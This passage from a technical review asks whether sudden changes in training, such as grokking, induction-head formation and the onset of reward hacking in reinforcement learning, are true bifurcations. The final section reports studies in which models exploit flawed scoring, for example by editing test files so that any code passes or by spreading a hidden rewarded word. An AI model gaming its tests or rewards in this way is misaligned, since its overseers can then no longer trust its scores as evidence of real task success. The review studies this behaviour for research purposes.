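where σᵢ² is the variance of the activity along direction i. Because these are curvatures of a loss, positive values mean stability. The lowest one reaches zero when b equals 1 divided by the largest variance. With ten clusters and a largest variance of 4, for example, the threshold is b = 0.25. The eigenvalue is 0.004 at b = 0.2 and −0.006 at b = 0.3. Above the threshold the centers move apart along the direction of greatest variance, in a pitchfork bifurcation with soft onset.

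Both sides of this condition change during training. The probe raises b as it fits the activity, and the network spreads its activity out, which lowers the threshold. In 15 runs on modular addition, b rose above the threshold between steps 34 and 60. With p = 97, a weight decay of 1.0 and 30% of the pairs used for training, b crossed the threshold at step 37 on average, and the network memorized the training pairs at about step 253 and generalized at step 8,900. Yang interprets this to mean that the network spends the time in between near a state that is already unstable, and that weight decay determines how quickly it leaves.

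Yang measured these escape times at six decay values, with three runs at each. They rose from 8,900 steps at a decay of 1.0 to 147,167 at 0.1. They were roughly proportional to λ^(−1.23), where λ is the decay, so halving the decay made the escape time about 2.3 times as long. The fit is looser than Yang indicates, since it misses the average escape time at 0.2 by about a quarter. Yang describes the exponent as an empirical result for this task and does not derive it from the bifurcation.

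The derivation of the pitchfork is sound, but it concerns the probe, which is passive, meaning that its loss does not affect the network's weights. Yang has therefore proved that an arrangement of cluster centers loses stability, but not that the network does. Several of Yang's own measurements make a close link between the two doubtful.

The crossing happened in every run, at almost the same step for every decay tested. The runs included three with zero decay that never grokked, and these ended farther past the threshold than the runs that did. Training on half of the pairs instead of 30% delayed the average crossing from step 37 to step 54, but generalization came at step 1,250 instead of step 8,900. The crossing also came before memorization, so there was no memorized solution to escape from yet.

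The zero-decay runs are a weak control because they lasted only 50,000 steps, while networks with decays of 0.1 and 0.2 needed about 147,000 and 88,000 steps to generalize.

The delay that Itin found after a slow crossing also doesn't explain the wait before grokking. That delay depends on how long disturbances shrank before the crossing, and here the stable period lasted about 37 steps, far too short to explain a wait of nearly 9,000 steps. The crossing is at most a precondition for grokking, and something else determines when grokking happens.

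### Slow decay without a threshold

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, explains the delay without any loss of stability. Moving the weights along the flat directions of the training loss changes no training answer. Some of these directions do not affect unseen examples either, but the others do, and memorization leaves the weights displaced along them. The training loss exerts no force there, so only weight decay removes the displacement. For training with momentum β, the number of steps needed to shrink it from size s to size ε is approximately

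k ≈ ((1 − β)/(ηλ)) × ln(s/ε)

With learning rate η = 0.05, weight decay λ = 0.002 and momentum β = 0.95, a weight component that only weight decay acts on takes about 2,300 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size, although the training loss settles within a few hundred. The multipliers along such directions stay below 1 as long as λ is positive, so no bifurcation occurs.

These results are exact for models that are linear in their weights. In one such model, Kim enlarged the displacement tenfold after memorization. No training answer changed, and generalization occurred about 1,100 steps later, matching the formula. This mainly confirms the algebra, because the formula has to hold in that model.

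The harder test used a two-layer network on modular addition with p = 17 and 27 combinations of learning rate η, decay λ and momentum β. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in time, the number of steps was nearly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. In the run Kim examined in detail, the test loss approached its final value 25% more slowly than predicted. Displacement along directions that had been flat at step 2,000 shrank several times more slowly still. Kim infers that the flat directions rotated as the network learned new features. The linear account therefore predicts the timing roughly but misses part of the process. This evidence comes from runs that all used the same initialization and training set.

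Kim does not explain why the jump is abrupt, but Pracher and colleagues suggest a simple cause. A network's answer becomes correct when the right option's score exceeds all the others, so smooth changes in the scores can flip many answers at about the same time. Suppose the displacement shrinks by 0.01% per step, and every answer on unseen examples flips to correct when the displacement is between 11% and 9% of its original size. Accuracy on those examples then stays flat for 22,000 steps and finishes rising in the next 2,000.

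The model of Pracher and colleagues goes further than Kim's by letting the features change. It follows a single pattern that is useful for the task. One variable is the error that remains in this pattern, and the other, Λ, measures how easily training can adjust the network's output along it. Decay prevents a perfect fit even after every training answer is correct. The remaining error drives Λ up while decay pulls it down, and the two balance at

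Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

where y is the size of the pattern in the target, a is the strength of the feedback, and λ is the decay in suitably scaled units. If a is positive, this steady state is stable at every positive decay.

Even so, the model has an upper limit on decay. Suppose the network generalizes only if Λ reaches 0.5, and let ay = 1. The steady value is 0.62 at λ = 0.5, exactly 0.5 at λ = 0.75, and 0.41 at λ = 1. Networks with a decay below 0.75 eventually generalize, and the others never do. If every run were allowed to settle, accuracy would show a sharp, repeatable threshold, even though the underlying steady state moves smoothly and never loses stability. A reproducible switch in settled accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a bifurcation than it first appears.

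Pracher and colleagues also point out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is weak evidence about the mechanism, because ridge regression, a linear method with fixed features, produces the same scaling.

### Holding the weight norm fixed

Another proposed threshold is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with p = 59. The networks generalized when their norm fell to about 55. This value varied by only 1–2% as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%. With stronger weight decay, changing the learning rate tenfold barely changed the norm at which the networks generalized, although the time to reach it changed sevenfold.

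To test whether the norm caused the transition, they held it at a chosen value after memorization by rescaling all the weights at every step. The table gives the results at a learning rate of 0.001, with 16 runs per setting.

| Held norm | Relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

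Networks generalized at every norm tested. Between 0.85 and 1.25 times the usual norm, the time to generalize grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each 10% increase in relative norm. At 1.30 times, no network generalized before step 20,000, and a few had not when the runs ended at step 30,000, but all of them did in longer runs. The group's earlier high-norm runs ended at step 20,000, so the group took the result as proof that a large norm prevents grokking, and the decay sweep could be misread in the same way.

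*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* applies the most direct test for a bifurcation yet applied to grokking, by holding the weight norm on either side of its supposed threshold. The eventual behavior was the same on both sides, so within the tested range the norm affects how quickly the transition happens but not whether it happens. The paper leaves open whether a ceiling exists at much larger norms.

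The experiment also limits where the formula based on the shrinking sum of squares applies, because these networks generalized without any net shrinkage. Rescaling keeps the overall size of the weights constant but lets their proportions change, so displacement along flat directions could still decline relative to everything else. After a single rescaling, the norm drifted back and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of its normal value.

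The norm matters less in networks that rescale their activity, for example through layer normalization. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, holding one group of weights above its usual norm at most doubled the delay. Without layer normalization, the exponential law held and was twice as steep as in the two-layer network. Modern language models nearly always include some form of such normalization, so their total weight norm is a poor candidate for a general control parameter.

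### How many directions take part

Near a true bifurcation, one or a few directions should govern the change. Xu's measurements seem at first sight to fit this. The networks had over 300,000 parameters, but combining 4 to 8 principal directions of their path through weight space was enough to reconstruct a network that generalized.

However, a path can have few principal directions without having a dominant mode. If displacement along thousands of flat directions shrinks by the same factor at every step, the weights move in a straight line, and one principal direction describes the whole path. Kim's small network had 6,528 weights, and after memorization, 3,842 directions were flat for the training set. Using 120 unseen pairs, each with 17 output scores, Kim found that moving along the flat directions could change all 2,040 scores independently. At least 2,040 directions could therefore affect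 generalization, which is the most this test could detect.

Xu's controls also weaken the case for a few dominant directions. In the three-task networks, the leading direction accounted for 70–80% of the movement in runs without decay, which never generalized, but only 50–55% in runs that generalized. Removing less than 10% of the gradient component outside the main directions prevented grokking, so the small movements mattered too. The final solutions were also spread across all the weights, and scaling every weight up or down by 5% destroyed their performance.

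Yang's theory has few unstable directions because of how it is set up. With ten clusters, the centers can separate in nine independent ways, all along the same axis of the network's activity. This small number is a property of the probe and does not show how many directions in weight space are involved.

### Telling a loss of stability from a slow drift

The two explanations differ most at low decay. If stability changes at some positive decay, the delay should grow without limit as λ approaches that value from above, and below it the network should never generalize, however long it trains. If grokking is a slow drift, the delay multiplied by the decay should stay roughly constant as λ approaches zero. Existing data do not settle this, because Yang's six averages fit the formula 10,600/(λ − 0.035), with a threshold at 0.035, almost as well as they fit the power law. At a decay of 0.03, the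 power law gives a grokking time of about 680,000 steps, while the other formula implies that the network never generalizes. A few runs of two million steps at this decay would distinguish the two, and the networks are small enough to make such runs practical.

A quicker test is to push the weights in a random direction. Near an unstable state, a larger deviation takes less time to grow, so the push should make grokking happen sooner. In Kim's account, a random push along the flat directions adds displacement that weight decay must then remove, so it should delay grokking. Both the speedup and the delay should grow with the logarithm of the push's size. Kim has shown the delay only in the linear model.

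Lowering the weight decay λ after grokking would also help distinguish slow drift from a bifurcation. Under slow drift, a network that has generalized should keep its solution even at zero decay, because nothing pushes it back toward memorization. After a bifurcation with soft onset at a positive decay, the network should return to memorizing once λ falls below the threshold. In the norm-separation study, Truong and colleagues followed their networks for 5,000 steps after grokking and saw no reversal, but they did not change the decay.

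The most direct evidence would be an eigenvalue of the training process. Xu found strongly negative curvature in the loss both with weight decay, where the networks generalized, and without it, where they did not. But negative curvature at weights that are still moving does not show that a steady state has lost stability. Memorization may also not be a steady state. The norm-separation study proves that a perfectly memorized solution cannot be one at any positive decay, because its training gradient is zero and cannot balance the pull of decay. In practice a small training error remains, and its gradient might provide that balance. Researchers would have to find such a balanced state and follow its largest multiplier as they raise the decay. If the multiplier reaches the stability boundary where grokking begins, the bifurcation account is right. If no such state exists at any positive decay,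 grokking cannot be explained by memorization losing stability.

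## Abrupt drops in the training loss of language models

In language models, the training loss itself can drop abruptly, whereas a network that groks has already fitted its training examples. The best-studied drop occurs when a model forms induction heads. At each position in a text, the parts of a transformer called attention heads gather information from earlier positions. An induction head is an attention head that uses this information to continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head finds the word that followed the first "Marie" and makes "Curie" more likely.

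An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the word just before it. The induction head then finds a position marked with the current word and copies the word there.

According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads form within a narrow window of training, which is visible as a bump on the loss curve. Outside that window, the curve only gets flatter as training continues. Models with a single layer show no bump because they are too shallow to form the two-step circuit that induction heads depend on.

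*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) isolates the effect in transformers trained to label an item from examples given in the same input. Accuracy first stalled at about 50%, with a loss of log 2, as expected from guessing between two equally likely labels. Then the loss fell suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99% as the induction heads formed. In the finished model, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, those heads had helped to lower the loss directly, so the model had first used a cruder method.

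The gradient of a fixed loss drives this change steadily. But the curves only track change over training time, so they don't show whether any state gained or lost stability.

### A sudden drop without a bifurcation

Two weights are enough to produce the same kind of curve. Suppose that only the product of a and b matters and that the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The weights could stand for a previous-token head and an induction head, since neither is much use without the other. Under gradient flow, weights that start equal stay equal, and their common value u follows

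du/dt = u(1 − u²)

u takes about 4.1 time units to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 and only 1.3 more to reach 0.9. The loss falls from 0.50 to 0.46 over the first 3 units, then to 0.02 over the next 2.3. A single weight a with the loss ½(1 − a)² would produce no plateau, because a weight starting near zero would move fastest at the beginning.

As with the earlier equation dx/dt = x(1 − x), no parameter changes during this run, and neither does the stability of any state. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, a steady state that attracts nearby points along some directions and repels them along others. Its eigenvalues are −1 along the direction a = −b and +1 along a = b throughout the run. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the plateau by 2.3 time units, but the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the same time. The timing of the drop therefore depends on how close to the saddle training began, and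 there is no critical moment to predict.

The same system does have a bifurcation if one adds weight decay of strength λ:

du/dt = u(1 − λ − u²)

Above λ = 1 the origin is stable and the model learns nothing. Below λ = 1, u settles at √(1 − λ) or its negative, so the threshold is a pitchfork bifurcation with soft onset. Separate models trained until they settle would reach a product ab of 0 at decay strength λ = 1.1 and 0.1 at λ = 0.9. Yet a run at λ = 0, far from the threshold, still has a long plateau and a steep drop, so the drop is a separate event from the bifurcation, even though both occur in the same equation.

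One could run a comparable experiment with induction heads by varying the share of repeated passages in the training text from run to run. If the heads never form below some share, however long training lasts, and the strength they settle at grows from zero above it, that would be good evidence of a bifurcation. If the heads only take longer to form at lower shares, the saddle is the better explanation.

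### From one saddle point to the next

Larger models can pass several saddle points in turn. For example, a model might have two independent pairs of weights, each learning its own pattern, one of strength 1 and the other of strength 0.5. The loss is ½(1 − a₁b₁)² + ½(0.5 − a₂b₂)². If all four weights start at 0.001, the stronger pattern is half learned at time 6.9 and the weaker one at 13.1. In between, the loss stays near 0.12 for a while.

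The weights start near a saddle where neither pattern has been learned, pass close to another where only the stronger one has, and end at a minimum. Near each saddle, the weights for a pattern grow at a rate equal to its strength, so those for the stronger pattern grow much larger even if the difference in strength is modest. Saddle-to-saddle learning resembles a bifurcation in that a few fast-growing directions dominate each drop, but it differs in that all three steady states exist throughout training and their eigenvalues stay fixed.

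*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes this alternation of long plateaus and sharp drops in networks that start with small weights. Mathematicians have proved it for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. As of 2025, no one had proved it for the whole training of deeper networks, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* cautiously describes the plateau it reports as perhaps a sign of a saddle point.

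Researchers can test for a saddle by checking whether, during the plateau, the gradient is small and the loss curves downward along a few directions. Pushing the weights slightly along those directions should make the drop happen sooner, as in the push test for grokking.

A bifurcation could still be involved if the previous-token head changes the conditions under which the induction head grows. Suppose the induction head's growth rate is p − λ, where p measures how developed the previous-token head is and λ is weight decay. The state without an induction head is then stable while p is below λ and unstable above it. This is a change of stability in the system with p held fixed, much as the flip at the edge of stability occurs in the system with its sharpness held fixed. One could test for it by freezing the first layer at several stages of training and training only the second. A growth rate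 that changes sign across these stages would support a bifurcation, while one that is positive from the start would not.

### The exchange under the Timaeus announcement

The question of whether these drops should be called phase transitions came up publicly in October 2023, when Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, announced its launch on the Alignment Forum. Its research program, developmental interpretability, rests on the idea that phase transitions organize learning. If so, detecting them might help developers stop dangerous capabilities or values from forming. Timaeus acknowledged that nobody yet knew how common such transitions are or whether they are a good target for alignment work.

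One commenter asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks other than toy models. The commenter wrote that many realistic models have S-shaped loss curves, but that a phase transition in the physicist's sense requires a change in the minima of some kind of energy. In the commenter's view, the formation of induction-like heads probably did not involve such a change, and more likely reflected a task in which several components have to be right at once, as in the two-weight example.

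Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who set the research agenda that Timaeus follows, replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition. A dynamical transition is the S-shaped curve itself, where one critical point of the loss influences training for some time and then another does. (Critical points are places where the gradient is zero, so they include saddles.) In a Bayesian transition, the posterior moves abruptly from one region of weight space to another as the number of examples n passes a critical value. The posterior is the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to each setting of the weights given the data.

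Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, gives an approximate rule for when this happens. For large n, the posterior favors the region with the lowest value of

nL + k ln n

where L is the average loss per example and k is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and k = 10, while region B has a loss of 0.49 and k = 15. The simpler region A wins when data are scarce and B wins when they are plentiful, with the switch at about n = 4,170. By this formula the posterior favors A by about 4 to 1 at 4,000 examples and B by more than 1,600 to 1 at 5,000.

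Murfet's proposed link between the two notions follows from the same formula. If training moves from A to B and lowers the loss, a Bayesian transition may be "standing behind" the move. For large enough n, the only real condition is that B has the higher learning coefficient. Otherwise B is favored at every n, because its loss is lower and its coefficient is no higher, so there is no transition. This condition is hard to prove for a realistic network, but researchers can estimate the coefficients and compare them. Murfet accepted that Bayesian transitions had not yet been established outside toy models, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

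The commenter then asked people who write "phase transition" to state whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise. That request seems right, but it doesn't go far enough for the comparison with a bridge, because neither of Murfet's notions is a bifurcation. A dynamical transition can be a passage between saddles that never change. In a Bayesian transition, n is at least a proper control parameter, but regions A and B exist both below and above the critical n. Only their ranking changes, and neither has to lose its stability under gradient descent.

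### What the local learning coefficient showed

After the announcement, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, including Murfet, made the measurements he had in mind. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the local learning coefficient through training. The coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights around a minimum shrinks as one tightens the definition of "nearly optimal". Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes ½, a direction in which it rises with the fourth power contributes ¼, and a completely flat one contributes nothing. A low value therefore means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix cannot distinguish a flat direction from a fourth-power one, because they are zero for both.

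Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters for 50,000 steps. They divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient stopped rising or falling, then looked for changes in behavior and structure.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | common word pairs |
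| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | longer common phrases, use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

The stages match changes inside the model well, and runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages. While induction heads formed, the loss fell and the coefficient rose, which meets Murfet's condition for a Bayesian transition. The stage in which previous-token heads formed does not meet it, because both the loss and the coefficient fell. The condition also does little to single out notable changes, since the final stage met it too, although Hoogland and colleagues found nothing notable in that stage.

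The figures also make the change look less abrupt than it is usually described. The two stages in which the circuit formed lasted 10,500 steps, or 21% of the run. The loss fell more slowly in these stages than in the one before them. It fell by about 0.22 per thousand steps in the earlier stage, by 0.09 while previous-token heads formed and by 0.05 while induction heads formed. The circuit's formation would look quicker on a logarithmic time axis from step 1 to step 50,000, where the two stages take up only 9% of the width. The heads that later formed the circuit started to pass information to each other even earlier, before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of induction, as one would expect of something growing from a small value.

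A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit a linear rule from examples in its input. Its coefficient rose by 149 as it learned to use those examples, then fell by 12.3 and 44.1 over two later stages. In those later stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The theory of saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks predicts only increasing complexity, so it does not cover these stages, and Hoogland and colleagues know of no theory that does.

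They treat the results as suggestive and call for work on whether changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. The coefficient is mathematically defined at a minimum of the loss, but at most points in training the weights are still moving. They also note that bifurcation theory looks mainly at the boundary between stages, while their method compares the start of a stage with its end. A table like theirs therefore cannot show whether an eigenvalue crosses zero. More direct tests of singular learning theory have stayed small. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025), for example, uses toy settings.

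### A transition in generated words

Hong and Hong (2025) claimed that small language models undergo phase transitions, in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, for 600 epochs and with five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

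Several measures changed together around epochs 230–250, though the training and validation losses stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, while the number of different correct words began to grow faster.

Hong and Hong's main measure is how evenly correct words are spread. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct ones in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, D, equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare events that occur independently. D fell from near 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to near 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpret this as a reorganization in which correct words become regular and errors become random. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure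 how much the distribution of counts differed from a Poisson distribution with the same mean. For correct words, the divergence rose sharply in the same epochs.

However, a much simpler process would produce the flip. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a 21-word window then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so D is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.90, D falls from 0.95 to 0.10 for correct words and rises from 0.05 to 0.90 for incorrect ones, without any change in how the words are arranged. The divergence from a Poisson distribution grows with p for the same reason. The binomial distribution would be a better baseline because it describes independent successes and failures.

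So D and the divergence may largely reflect that the model got more words right. Hong and Hong also report that D for correct words briefly moved back toward 1 during the transition. If the words were independent, this would happen only if the share of correct ones dipped, which is plausible at a time when incorrect forms were multiplying. Even if the measures did reveal a real reorganization, the experiment varied only training time, so it doesn't show which steady state, if any, lost stability.

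### Jumps created by the score

A word counts as correct only if all its characters are right, and this kind of all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a model must produce an answer of 20 tokens (the words or word fragments that language models write in) and gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Probability of each token being right | Loss per token | Probability that all 20 are right |
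|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0001% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.02% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |

The probability per token rises by 0.15 from each row to the next. An exact-match score would barely rise with the first two improvements, then rise so much with the third that the model would seem to have gained a new ability.

Wei and colleagues had reported that "emergent" abilities appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued, in Hong and Hong's summary, that most of these jumps turn into smooth curves when continuous scores replace all-or-nothing ones. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some discontinuities could be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models. Scoring could also make gradual changes look sudden in misalignment studies that count only answers beyond a cutoff.

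If there were a jump with model size, model size would at least be a suitable control parameter, but the 2023 argument removes the evidence for such a jump.

Hong and Hong answer that they used several continuous measures and that all of them changed in the same epochs. This only partly answers the objection, because most of their measures require first sorting words into correct and incorrect, and several could follow from a rise in one underlying probability. Induction heads provide stronger evidence. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the loss, which is a continuous score, fell from log 2 to almost zero. The choice of metric cannot explain that drop, although movement away from a saddle point can.

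Continuous scores have the opposite weakness, because averaging can hide abrupt changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that the loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, so even learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the curve. If a new skill affects one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average falls by only 0.002. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that no behavior changed suddenly, especially if the behavior is rare. Measuring the loss on only the relevant tokens avoids both problems, but it requires knowing in advance which behavior to look for.

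## The onset of reward hacking in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model learning to program might receive a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. If it can edit the tests, it can make them accept any code. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a hack as an output that receives the reward even though its answer fails an exact check that is not used in training.

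A model that forms induction heads learns from a fixed body of text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples. A behavior that earns reward therefore appears more often in the next batch and receives more reinforcement. This feedback can make reward hacking spread abruptly, and broader misalignment sometimes follows.

### What drives the growth and what damps it

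Optimization pressure resembles a steady wind more closely in reward hacking than in the other cases. Reinforcement learning amplifies hacks only if some attempts already contain them, just as wind adds energy to a bridge deck only if the deck is already moving. At each training step, the push toward hacking equals the number of hacks in the batch times the margin by which a hack's reward exceeds the average, and the learning rate determines how much this push changes the weights. As long as the scoring rule and its flaw stay the same, the push continues until nearly every attempt is a hack.

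Several things can slow the growth of reward hacking. Success without hacking raises the average reward, which a hack must exceed to be reinforced. Developers can also subtract reward for hacks they detect. Many training methods include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs become less like those of the original model.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows that a hack spread more slowly when a model could still improve at its intended task. The AI company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts under formatting rules, and secretly added a bonus for the word "silver". When the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, the word appeared in half of all outputs within 38 steps. This took 47 to 51 steps when the rules were trivially easy, and 58 to 77 when the model could still gradually improve at following them. Training ranks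 attempts against each other, so if they all score alike on the visible task, the hidden bonus determines the ranking. Forbidding words that contain the letter "v", which should have blocked "silver", made the hack spread faster because it made the visible task harder.

### A growth model with one variable

Let p be the share of attempts that hack and s their reward advantage, scaled by the learning rate. The simplest model is

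dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

The equation includes the factor p because training can reinforce only the hacks it samples, and the factor 1 − p because hacks have no advantage once every attempt is a hack. Hacking grows from a starting share p₀ to one half in ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)/s steps. With s = 0.1 per step, this takes about 69 steps from 0.1% and about 46 from 1%.

The steep rise in reward hacking over time is not a bifurcation, because the state without hacking is unstable from the first step, just as x = 0 is in the earlier equation dx/dt = x(1 − x).

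A bifurcation requires s itself to change sign. The eigenvalue is s at p = 0 and −s at p = 1, so the two states exchange stability when s passes through zero. The settled share jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as s turns positive, which resembles hard onset. But there is no hysteresis, because the switch happens at s = 0 in both directions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested both sides of such a threshold by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs, using a checker that made random errors at fixed rates. Their control parameter J is the share of correct programs the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, so when J is negative, the checker accepts a larger share of wrong programs than of correct ones. Accuracy started at about 12.8%. After 1,410 steps it was 20.8% at J = 1, about 15% at J = 0.3, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J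 = −0.1.

Learning therefore reversed direction about where the theory predicts. The speed fits less well, because the collapse at an advantage of −0.1 was far larger than the gain at 0.3, even though the advantage was only a third as large in magnitude. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote programs too long for the training software, which cut the programs off and gave no reward.

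Their theory also changes the growth model. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt with others at the same prompt and divides by the spread of their rewards. If hacks always receive the reward and nothing else does, the hacking share follows

dp/dt = η[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

where η is the learning rate. Rare hacks then grow much more slowly than in the simple model. At a share of 0.1%, the percentage growth per step is only about a tenth of what it is at 10%. The eigenvalue at p = 0 is also exactly zero whether hacks have the advantage or not, so stability changes hands at the threshold without any eigenvalue crossing zero. The nonlinear terms decide everything.

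Prime Intellect ran another experiment that provides data for comparing the two equations. Its model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different hidden word. In the table, each equation's constant is chosen so that the equation matches the result for "ocean".

| Word | Share at start | Steps to half, measured | Simple model | GRPO equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 53 | 76 |
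| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 47 | 54 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 34 | 24 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 20 | 10 |

The GRPO equation fits better overall, though not for "copper". The starting shares are all multiples of 1/640, so the researchers may have seen "Tuesday" only once before training. An estimate from one occurrence could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

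Prime Intellect also found that the reward variance caused by the hidden word peaked within two steps of the word appearing in half of all outputs. This is expected, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs that earn it, and this is largest when p is one half. The peak is therefore not in itself evidence of a bifurcation, although growing variance can be a sign that one is near.

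### What a KL penalty does to the threshold

A KL penalty of strength β removes the exchange of stability. Adding the penalty term that Rad and colleagues use to the simple model gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[s − β(ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)))]

where p₀ is the original model's hacking share. If p₀ is 0.1%, hacking settles at 13% for s = 5β, 52% for s = 7β and 96% for s = 10β. The settled share rises steeply but continuously, and its eigenvalue is −β whatever the value of s, so no state ever loses stability. Someone who compared only s = 4β and s = 10β would see a jump from 5% to 96% and could easily infer a threshold.

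This result assumes small steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes the opposite extreme, in which GRPO fully optimizes the model against each batch before drawing the next. The share of rewarded outputs, which would include hacks, then follows a step-by-step rule that can have several steady states and can undergo a flip bifurcation. For p₀ = 0.1%, the rule has a stable low share if β is above roughly 5.7, but at β = 5 the share alternates between about 0.2% and 6%. Finite steps make the flip possible, as they do in gradient descent.

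Developers typically use much weaker penalties. Mroueh trained a small model on mathematics problems with β = 0.1. Under the idealized rule, that value would take the rewarded share almost straight to 100%. In the actual run, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate swung up and down on some problems, but each estimate used 50 samples, so noise could explain part of that.

### Correct answers, hacks and failures

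A hack often earns exactly as much reward as a correct answer, which a model with two categories leaves out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides outputs into correct answers, hacks and rejected attempts. The expected reward depends only on the share of outputs the checker accepts, so it can rise while hacks make up a growing part of that share.

Suppose correct answers earn 1, failures earn 0 and hacks earn 1 − c, where c is a penalty for hacking. In the simple growth model, extended to these three categories, the ratio of hacks to correct answers changes at a rate proportional to −c. Any positive penalty therefore shrinks the share of hacks toward zero, provided some attempts are correct. With no penalty, the ratio stays constant and training is exactly at the threshold.

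Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the model most prone to hacking. All three reduced hacking to below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. Penalty size is a good candidate for the control parameter. A finer sweep between 0 and 0.25, with each run continued until hacking stops changing, would show whether the final share of hacking switches at a penalty of zero.

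GRPO probably changes the ratio of hacks to correct solutions even without a penalty. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start takes over. A perfect hack earns the same reward as a correct solution, so it should also take over if it starts out more common. That would happen on a hard problem where 2% of attempts are hacks and 1% are correct, but not on an easy one where 30% are correct.

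### A small share of hacks in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can set that starting point. Khalifa and colleagues used an environment where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target value and can edit both the problem file and the test file. They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and only two learned to hack.

They then took the models that hadn't hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the tests, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that turned out to be hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to exploit the tests, and one with 7 billion parameters ended up hacking on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so contaminated data did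 not always lead to hacking. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the training on the 7-billion-parameter model, its hacking rate stayed near zero.

To vary the contamination, they fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking rose most slowly at 5%. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every contamination level, as expected if contamination only raises p₀. The two Qwen models leveled off at 19% and 40% with 5% contamination but at 45–52% with more. The simple growth model does not predict this difference, but a system whose outcome depends on its starting point could produce it.

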